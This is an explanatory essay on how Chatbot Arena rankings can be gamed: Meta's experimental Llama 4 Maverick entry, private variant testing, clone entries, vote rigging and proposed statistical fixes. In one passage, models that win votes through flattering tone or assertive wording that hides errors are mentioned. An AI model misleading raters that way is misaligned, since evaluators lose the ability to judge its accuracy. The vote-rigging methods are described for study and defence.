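Style control had been in place for seven months when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. This put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. AINews reported that Meta said it had "optimized for conversationality" in this version.

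Users soon noticed that Meta's public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena answers. *Llama 4*, in the newsletter Interconnects, called Meta's approach "sneaky" and criticised the company for not releasing the model behind its main result.

Arena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena wrote that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the public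 version to the site, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd.

Meta denied doing anything wrong. It told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online (*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*) pointed out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta hadn't said that the score didn't apply to the freely available model.

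Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality users reported on services that were still setting the model up. He also denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions. Setup problems might have lowered the public version's rank on Arena, but they can't explain why Meta had entered a different model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, Slashdot reported in *'Results Were Fudged'*.

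### What the correction misses

The Maverick case also tested style control. With the correction on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd place. If length and markup explained the whole difference between the two versions, the correction should have brought them close together. Ranks exaggerate the gap, since many models had nearly the same score, and the experimental version may have been better in some ways. But some of its appeal probably came from features that style control didn't measure.

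*Feedback Forensics* (2025) looked for such features with software that labels personality traits in AI answers, and compared the two Mavericks trait by trait. Arena responded in April 2025 with sentiment control. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a Gemini model label the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, then added these labels and the number of emojis to the regression. This lowered the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 in the ranking and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7.

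Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Those raw figures overstate the effect of tone if better models also tend to write more positive replies. The regression, which controls for each model's strength, gave coefficients of 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so the widely noticed emojis in Maverick's answers were apparently not what won it votes.

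A harsh tone can be part of a good answer when the user asks for one. Very negative replies beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them and preferred a model that did so properly.

The same problem affects length. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational, and that a worked explanation may make an answer both longer and better. If half of the 43-point advantage for length comes from useful explanation, style control takes about 21 points too many from a model whose answers are longer by one unit. That is three times the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and markup, which could show how much of the 43 points to remove.

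A single style coefficient also averages over different uses. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It went back to the uncorrected Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search ranking while it studied the difference.

Developers can also adapt, because they know which features the correction covers. They can use fewer headers and work on features it doesn't cover. Neither style control nor sentiment control has a term for praising the user or for assertive wording, so a model whose confident tone hides its mistakes, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, would keep any votes it gained that way. Arena can add new terms, but only after somebody has noticed a trick and found a way to measure it.

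### Is pleasing users the point?

Arena's operators don't accept that a model does anything wrong by appealing to voters. LMArena, as the site was then called, wrote that when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing!" Its leaderboard is meant to show which models people prefer. On this view, a chatbot is a product, so if people enjoy a friendly one, friendliness is part of its quality, and a statistician who corrects for it is substituting their own taste for the users'. LMArena also argued that developers can't prepare for the test because about 70% of each month's prompts are new. New prompts prevent memorised answers, but a cheerful or confident manner works on them too.

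The argument is persuasive for much of what people call style. Someone who likes a warm tone isn't mistaken about anything, and would probably still like it after checking every fact in the answer. But padding and assertive wording can mislead raters. Goldberg and colleagues' raters thought the padded reviews covered more than they did, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers thought the assertive answers contained fewer errors. Both groups would presumably have changed their scores if they had known the truth. A careful and fully informed judge could therefore count warmth as part of quality, but not the appearance of thoroughness or accuracy.

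Voters may have sincerely preferred the experimental Maverick, but it did badly even as a product because they couldn't download it.

What users do with an answer may be better evidence of how well it serves them than which answer they liked at first sight. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks. Instead of relying on votes alone, it uses signals such as whether people download the resulting file, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. These measures can have loopholes too. One of them, steerability, originally recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the formula on 30 September 2026.

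## How much does entering many versions and keeping the best raise a score?

A developer who can't predict what judges will like can cherry-pick, by making many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores highest. A single model also gives a different answer each time it runs, so its developer can cherry-pick among the answers and publish only the best ones.

### Hand-picked samples and edited demonstrations

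OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), which included samples of the model's writing. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" because its staff had chosen the samples by hand, though they thought the samples fairly representative. OpenAI also said that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. At that rate, five tries have a 97% chance of producing at least one reasonable sample. Someone who sees only the best of five can't tell GPT-2 from a model that succeeds every time, so the success rate was more informative than the samples.

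Google used still images and written prompts, not a voice conversation, to make a December 2023 video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a Google employee and talk with him as he drew and played games, The Decoder's *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach* (2023) reported. The prompt for one scene included the words "Hint: it's a game", although Gemini appeared in the video to recognise rock, paper, scissors by itself, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

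Google said in a note under the video that it had reduced delays and shortened Gemini's replies, and a linked blog post included the prompts. One of the company's vice-presidents insisted that the video was "completely real" (Robison, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, 2023). Google later unlisted it after an inquiry by a US advertising watchdog (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024). Viewers could not see how much help the model had needed, even if all its replies were genuine.

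A developer on Arena can choose which of its models to publish, but it can't hide a model's bad answers, because strangers write the prompts and every vote counts.

### What luck is worth in points

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, as many as Meta tested before Llama 4, the scores will differ only by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true score. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score.

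The number of votes determines the standard error. Between two evenly matched models, each vote is like a coin toss, so after $n$ votes the typical error in the observed win rate is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For 3,000 votes this is 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, the Bradley–Terry formula makes each percentage point worth about 7 Arena points, which gives

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points},$$

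or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The formula ignores ties and the uncertainty in opponents' scores, but it comes close to Arena's own figures. For the model with 4,273 votes in November 2026, it predicts a 95% margin of 10.4 points, and Arena listed 10.

The table shows how many points luck adds on average to the best of several equal variants.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
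|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten variants. Increasing the number from 27 to 50 adds at most three points. Collecting ten times as many votes cuts the gain by about two-thirds.

Gaining 13 points by luck would make a model appear to beat an equally good rival 52% of the time. Few users would notice such a difference, but 13 points is nearly twice the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026.

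### The Leaderboard Illusion

The main evidence about private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2 million Arena battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they started asking questions after noticing that Arena showed voters a Cohere model less often than commercial rivals' models.

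To find unreleased models, Singh and colleagues collected random battles from January to March 2025 and repeatedly asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google and one to the startup Reka, and found none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta in Arena's separate ranking for questions about images. The counts are approximate because models can answer wrongly. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but says that one developer tested 27 variants before publishing a model that took second place.

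Arena answered the main claims one by one.

The paper reports in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and elsewhere that testing 20 variants raised it by about 50. Arena replied that its own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is a believable estimate of the gain from luck alone.

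The two simulations measured different things because the variants in Singh and colleagues' version also differed in true strength. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of 27 points, over four times what luck produces with 3,000 votes. Arena objected in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the critics had chosen this spread arbitrarily. That criticism of the number is fair, but real variants do differ in strength, and Meta and Arena were the ones with the private scores needed to tell by how much.

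In March 2025 the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped and called the difference ordinary statistical noise.

The difference between the identical models' scores was noise, which is what the experiment set out to show. With margins of about 21 points either way, the scores of identical models should differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. A developer who publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average. When the margins overlap, readers can't tell from the votes which model is stronger, but a numbered ranking still places one above the other.

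The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, because two equal models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, or somewhat more often if these were the highest and lowest of several scores.

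**Access to private testing.** Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants. The old wording had evidently not made this clear, which would have disadvantaged any smaller laboratory that didn't know about the option.

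By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data, Google received 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only models with fully open-source licences, which the paper lists at 8.9%. Adding the open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which models to count as open.

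Prompts from Arena help developers prepare for future votes, partly because users repeat them. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it, while one whose model is hosted elsewhere may have to ask for a 20% sample. Testing more private variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. Arena said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

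The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

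Arena replied that this was not a result about Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test and an AI model, GPT-4o, picked the winners. Singh and colleagues had defended the test by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general, and may not hold for one trained on Arena conversations. The experiment can't show whether human voters would have agreed with GPT-4o, but if they had, the improvement would be worth about 205 Arena points.

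The flat MMLU score also doesn't prove that the model learned only to please Arena's users, because practice on real conversations could make a chatbot more helpful everywhere without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions. It would have been better to have people rate the three copies on prompts from outside Arena.

### Luck fades, but appeal lasts

Fresh votes remove the effect of luck faster if Arena discards the private votes. Suppose the best of 27 variants has gained 13 points by luck from 3,000 private votes. If Arena keeps those votes and adds 3,000 new ones, the expected gain from luck drops to about 6 points. After 27,000 new votes, it is about 1 point. If Arena discards the private votes when the model comes out, the expected gain disappears at once.

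Until 2025, Arena listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A developer could therefore launch a model with a score based entirely on the votes it had used to choose that model. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants this way would add about 15 points on average. Anyone who read only the launch announcement would miss a later correction.

Arena also argued that any sizeable lasting gain must come from real improvements to the model. This is true if "improvement" means that more voters prefer the model. But voters respond to both the quality of an answer and the impression it makes, so a developer who picks a variant by its votes is selecting for both.

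Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 27 variants vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 points in quality, 20 in impression and 6.3 in luck. The winner will on average score 46 points above the typical variant. Each source contributes in proportion to the square of its standard deviation, so quality accounts for 9 of these points, impression for 34 and luck for 3. Fresh votes, however many, will remove only the 3 points due to luck. Style control might remove some of the 34 due to impression, if they came from length or formatting.

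If the spreads were reversed, the same search would mostly find better models, so the effect of private testing depends on how the variants differ. A developer choosing between ways to fix coding errors is probably looking for quality, while one comparing degrees of friendliness may be looking for what impresses voters. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customised for conversation, would have kept most of its appeal however many people voted.

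### Clones as lottery tickets

A developer can also exploit luck without private testing, by publicly releasing several identical or nearly identical models and seeing which one ranks highest by chance. Hays and colleagues studied these clones and assumed that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so any advantage in their analysis comes from the limited number of votes, not from flattery or a faulty formula.

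If $n$ developers each enter one equally good model, each has a $1/n$ chance of coming first. A developer who enters $k$ copies while the others enter one has a chance of

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

Entering more copies of a model raises its developer's chance of ranking first without making the model any better. If ten developers have equally good models and nine of them enter one copy each, the tenth has a 10% chance of ranking first with one copy, 36% with five and 53% with ten.

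A clone also affects the other scores, because every model is now compared with it, and it can take votes from the model it copies. Hays and colleagues proved that this side effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes. An extra copy then helps any developer whose model has a real chance of winning, unless the developer is already certain to win.

Researchers estimated the gains by treating Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulating new votes. Entering one extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. The largest gains were in specialised rankings such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average and many scores were close together. Extra copies helped much less in the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair. The top models gained almost nothing, partly because a model that is usually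 second or third has little room to rise.

### How You-Rank-We-Rank works

Arena can't easily ban clones, because a developer can make small changes to a copy and call it a new model. The rule that Hays and colleagues propose, You-Rank-We-Rank, doesn't need to detect them:

1. Each developer ranks its own models from best to worst.
2. Arena collects votes and calculates scores in the usual way.
3. Arena gives each model the lowest score found among that model and all those its developer placed above it.

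In the last step, if a model scores higher than its developer's first choice, its score is lowered to match the first choice's. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,500, and one will score 1,506 and the other 1,494. The developer must name one as its first choice without knowing which will score higher.

| | Copy 1 (ranked first) | Copy 2 | Better score now | Better score under the rule |
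|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 is lucky | 1,506 | 1,494 | 1,506 | 1,506 |
| Copy 2 is lucky | 1,494 | 1,506 | 1,506 | 1,494 |

At present the developer always ends up with 1,506. Under the rule it gets 1,506 half the time and 1,494 half the time, an average of 1,500, the same as it would get with a single copy. The higher corrected score is always Copy 1's own score, so entering a second copy doesn't help the developer.

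The rule must take the minimum, because averaging the scores would let the developer keep half the gain. A related rule for authors who rank their own papers does average scores that contradict the author's order. Here, averaging would give both copies 1,500 whenever Copy 2 was lucky, so the developer would score 1,503 on average.

If developers rank their models correctly, the rule can't increase the largest error in any score. In Hays and colleagues' simulations, it nearly eliminated the benefit of cloning, though a few models could still gain about two places through the side effect on other scores. The rankings also became more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ordering their models.

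But developers may have a reason to lie. A company might have a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, neither of which can win the overall ranking, though the open one might win among open-weight models. If the company honestly puts the closed model first and that model gets an unluckily low score, the rule lowers the open model's standing too. Putting the open model first protects it. The company loses nothing it cares about, but readers of the overall ranking may see the two models in the wrong order.

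One variant of the rule applies the cut only when two models' margins of error overlap. A false order can then distort the ranking only until there are enough votes to tell the models apart. Another variant corrects scores separately within each ranking. The closed model then can't affect the open model's score in the open-weight ranking, so the company has no reason to lie about their order. But Arena would have to define every ranking in advance, and the same two models could appear in opposite orders in different rankings, which might confuse users.

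Neither variant stops a developer from regaining the advantage of multiple entries by submitting copies one at a time. It could enter a copy, see its score, then enter another and place it above the first, repeating this until one copy got lucky. Hays and colleagues leave this problem for future work, and it is a serious gap for a live site that adds models all year. The rule also doesn't address models that voters like for the wrong reasons, since their high scores aren't due to luck.

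### What Arena changed

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena planned to mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. A developer testing exactly ten would have avoided the label, although keeping the best of ten variants gives most of the gain from chance that keeping the best of 27 does. By 30 April 2026, Arena's policy applied the label to any model that had been tested anonymously and required "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number. It also required released models to match the tested ones.

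The critics had asked for five reforms, and the April 2026 policy fully adopted only one of them.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score permanently | Arena gave results for unreleased models to their developers privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, with no stated number |
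| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No equal shares |
| Choose match-ups to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Public list |

The last reform responds to a finding that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts, so the score may be a poor guide once users ask about different things.

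The critics wanted Arena to choose match-ups with a method that Chiang and colleagues had themselves proposed in 2024, which favours the pair whose margin of error would shrink most with one more vote. If two pairs were equally unpredictable, one with 100 votes would be about a thousand times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Rarely shown models would get more votes, but visitors would see the leading models less often. Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal exposure doesn't bias the scores, but reweighting can't shrink a rarely shown model's margin of error or give its developer more data.

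Basing the public score only on new votes removes more luck than a limit of three variants would. If Arena reused the private votes, the best of three equally good variants with 3,000 votes each would still gain about 5 points. Hays and colleagues also consider private testing harmless in this respect if the public score uses only new votes. But new votes don't stop a lab from choosing the variant that appeals most to voters or from collecting data through private tests, so the case for limits and disclosure now depends mainly on those two advantages.

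Arena has a commercial interest in these rules. In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, while promising to rank all public models by the same method regardless of commercial interest. It ranks models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, all of which are customers, according to Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, and it said it was taking on the role of a neutral third party, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

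Arena's paid service gives it a conflict of interest in deciding how much testing to permit. Customers pay according to how much evaluation they use, so a strict limit on testing could restrict the companies that bring in its revenue. The service began months after Singh and colleagues' paper, and they did not accuse Arena of altering votes for anyone.

Full publication also has drawbacks. Developers might test less if every failed experiment became public, and users would gain little from the scores of models they can't use. Singh and colleagues also suggested that developers disclose how many variants they had tested. Listing that number beside each score would let readers distinguish a developer's only entry from the best of 27, without revealing the failed designs.

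## Can a few votes, prompts or extra entries change a ranking?

An unchanged model can rise in Arena's ranking if somebody casts dishonest votes, asks questions that suit it, or enters extra models. All three methods exploit the way Arena combines votes.

### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

Suppose 45 voters prefer model A to model B and 55 prefer B to A, so B wins. Then a third model, C, enters. The first group ranks C between A and B, and the second group ranks it last. Under the Borda count, which some elections use, each voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0.

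| | Points from each of 45 voters | Points from each of 55 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 145 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 110 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 45 |

A now beats B by 145 points to 110, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. With C added, each voter in the first group gives A two points more than B instead of one, while each voter in the second group still gives B only one point more than A.

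Arena's voters don't rank all the models, but the Bradley–Terry method treats their votes much as a Borda count would. A model's Borda points equal the number of comparisons it would win if every voter compared every pair. A's 145 points, for example, are 45 wins over B and 100 over C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. So if every pair meets equally often, the model with more wins gets the higher score.

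Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the link between Borda and Bradley–Terry rankings in *Distributional Preference Learning* for the reward models used in RLHF, which also use the Bradley–Terry formula. On Arena, the two rankings can differ because some pairs of models meet more often than others.

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the 300 comparisons in the example moves A from 35 Arena points behind B to 92 points ahead. These scores imply that A should beat B 63% of the time, even though B won 55 of their 100 comparisons. The error arises because the formula gives each model a single strength, while the two groups of voters have different tastes. If the formula described voters perfectly, adding C would change the gap between A and B only by chance. Hays and colleagues assumed that it did, so the clones in their analysis gained from luck. When voters have different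 tastes, an extra entry can help a model no matter how many votes Arena collects.

### Three ways to exploit the arithmetic

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 stored Arena votes for 55 models.

People who want model A to outrank model B can use three strategies. In strategic voting, they vote against their real opinion. For example, voting for model C when they think B's answer is better takes a win away from B, which helps A even though A wasn't in the comparison. In strategic nomination, they enter extra models, such as C, that A beats more often than its rivals do. In strategic prompting, they ask questions that A is unusually good at answering and then vote honestly.

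| Method | Limit in the experiment | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Extra entries | 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Extra entries and chosen prompts | Both limits | 45 places |

These are the gains of the model that rose furthest, and most models gained less. Dishonest votes moved 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places. Extra entries usually raised a model by one to seven places, though one model rose from 19th to 4th. The combined method moved only nine models by more than ten places, so the gain of 45 was exceptional. The models that rose furthest tended to start just below a group of models with similar scores, so a small gain in points moved them past several others.

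The experiment probably overstates the effect of chosen prompts. Fleisig and colleagues searched about 40 languages for the one in which each model ranked highest, accepting any language with at least 20 votes, and then added copies of the existing votes in that language. Copying Hungarian votes, for example, moved a model called Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. But the best result among 40 small samples is often a lucky one, and copying it thousands of times gives that luck more weight in the ranking. Someone who actually submitted prompts in Hungarian would collect new votes, which would reflect only the model's true advantage. Models whose best language had few votes did tend to gain more, as one would expect if luck played a part.

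Extra entries can also shift a ranking without anyone intending it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some of these shifts but not all.

### How many votes it takes

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed for a given rise grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the board. A tenth of the votes is about 10,000 on a board like theirs, which is close in size to Arena's code and search rankings. On the main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes by their count, a tenth would be over 500,000. Rises of two or three places needed less than 2% of the votes, or fewer than 100,000 on a board of 5 million.

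A newly listed model's score is much easier to move because the model has few votes. In November 2026, 7 points separated first and second place on Arena. To gain that many points, a model that wins half its comparisons would need dishonest extra wins equal to about 2% of its existing votes. That is about 87 votes for a model with 4,273, the leader's total in one listing that month, and about 1,700 for a model with 84,375.

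*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in simulations on a larger set of 1.7 million stored votes. It took 381 dishonest votes to raise the last of 129 models by four places, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model to first. The simulated attacker voted only when the favoured model appeared, which was rare, so reaching first place took 206,000 prompts.

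In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used every comparison to promote a chosen model, including those in which it didn't appear. With 20,000 dishonest votes, they raised a set of mostly lower-ranked models by about ten places on average, compared with four when they rigged only the comparisons that included the model they were promoting. Models still gained five or six places when they appeared in none of the rigged comparisons. These results assume that the attacker knows which models wrote the anonymous answers. When the attacker didn't know this for half the comparisons, the average gain fell to between four and six places.

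Careless votes can change a ranking too. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random choices. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. The same share of dishonest votes raised all three by at least four places.

When two models are nearly tied, the order can depend on a handful of votes. Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of the 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap two versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the same version had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

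Surprising results have the most influence, because a vote changes a score more when the result is further from the formula's prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent would. But an attacker can't delete votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The finding mainly shows that the votes couldn't establish which of the top two models was better.

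Other boards were less fragile. Changing the leader required removing 18 of 10,501 votes on the web design board, 61 of 24,469 on the search board, and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with expert judges. Jenny Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's robustness mainly to the experts and the carefully written questions. However, MT-bench compared only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. NBA rankings, which involve no voters, support this second explanation, since removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

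### Has anyone rigged a live ranking?

These studies show that manipulation is possible, but none documents anyone changing a live ranking. Min and colleagues, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, and Fleisig and colleagues all worked with stored votes to avoid distorting the real results.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to a live test. On 13 October 2024, their program sent Arena 100 prompts and cast 100 votes, all ties to avoid contaminating the data. The program passed Arena's bot checks. This shows that a program could vote on the site at that time, but not that it could have voted often enough to change a model's ranking.

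In a January 2025 note published with Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' paper, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only weak reassurance, because some manipulation would be almost impossible to detect. For example, a burst of Hungarian prompts followed by honest votes could come from someone trying to rig the ranking or from students in a Hungarian university course.

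People outside the AI companies also have a reason to manipulate rankings, because they can bet on them. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) lists a betting market that paid out according to which model led Arena's ranking. One person has claimed online to have rigged Arena votes and profited from such bets, but the claim is unconfirmed.

### Verified voters and anomaly checks

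A site can't make dishonest voting impossible, since an attacker could hire real people, but it can make it expensive. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts or votes needed, $m$ is the number that the site allows per account, and the other terms are the prices of an account, an action and preparing the attack. Without defences, only the preparation costs much, an estimated $440. Requiring voters to log in raises the price of an account, and rate limits raise the number of accounts needed. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, moving the fifth-placed model to first would take 2,060 accounts.

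Discounting repeated prompts would raise an attacker's costs even more. The researchers estimate that it would add about $2.20 per action, or about $450,000 for the same attack. A developer promoting its own model could pay less because it can recognise that model's answers more easily. The rule would also affect honest users, who often repeat prompts.

When the paper appeared, Arena already used bot detection, rate limits and checks for suspicious voters, and it was adding logins. The checks compare a person's votes with those of ordinary users. In simulations, they caught crude rigging but missed subtler kinds. Arena could expose more riggers by publishing slightly altered scores and watching for voters who relied on them, but everyone else would get a less accurate ranking.

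Min and colleagues tried discarding improbable votes instead. Their strictest filter removed any vote for a model whose chance of winning, based on the scores, was below 30%. Dishonest votes still raised the favoured models by six or seven places. Such a filter would also seriously distort an honest ranking. If a model wins 75% of its comparisons with a weaker one, the filter would discard the 25% it loses, and the stronger model would appear to win every time.

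Checks on voters don't stop developers from submitting extra entries. They also do little against chosen prompts, because the people who write those prompts vote honestly.

### Equal weight for groups of prompts

Arena could limit the effect of chosen prompts by sorting prompts into groups and giving each group a fixed share of the score. Suppose a model wins 50% of 90,000 votes on English prompts and 80% of 1,000 votes on Hungarian ones, for an overall win rate of 50.3%. If its supporters add 9,000 Hungarian prompts and it keeps winning 80% of them, the overall rate rises to 53%, a gain of about 19 Arena points. If each language had a fixed share, the extra prompts would not change the model's score.

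Someone then has to choose each language's share of the score. Equal shares would give this model a score of 65% even without any rigging, because 1,000 Hungarian prompts would count as much as 90,000 English ones. They would also make dishonest votes in the smaller language far more powerful. Shares that match each language's normal traffic would avoid both problems, provided Arena measured the traffic before anyone manipulated it.

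The groups are also hard to define. Fleisig and colleagues repeated their experiment with prompts sorted by features such as creativity and mathematical content, and still raised one model by 14 places. Balancing the languages would not have prevented this. The researchers propose a version of Bradley–Terry in which additional similar prompts and answers count for less and less, whatever they have in common, but have not yet tested it.

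### Harmonic weighting

The Borda count lets extra entries push a rival down because each drop of one place in a voter's ranking loses the same number of points. The harmonic version gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so a drop of one place near the bottom makes little difference. In the example with 100 voters, B led A by 77.5 points to 72.5 before C entered. Adding C still reverses the order, but only narrowly, with A ahead by 72.5 to 70.

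Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in its elections, and Nauru, also a Pacific island state, uses the harmonic one. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, strategic voting and nomination have worked in Kiribati but seem much less effective in Nauru.

Arena's voters don't submit full rankings, so Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea. They ranked the models by their head-to-head records and multiplied the wins of the model in place $r$ by $(1-\beta) + \beta/r$. A $\beta$ of 0 leaves the votes unchanged, and a $\beta$ of 1 applies the full harmonic weights. The table shows how much models could gain from extra entries under this weighting, and how closely the new ranking agreed with the ordinary one (1 means perfect agreement).

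| $\beta$ | Largest gain | Average gain | Agreement with ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a weight of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A weight of 0.5 looks like the better compromise because it lowers both and changes the honest ranking less. They tested the weights only against extra entries, not against dishonest votes or chosen prompts.

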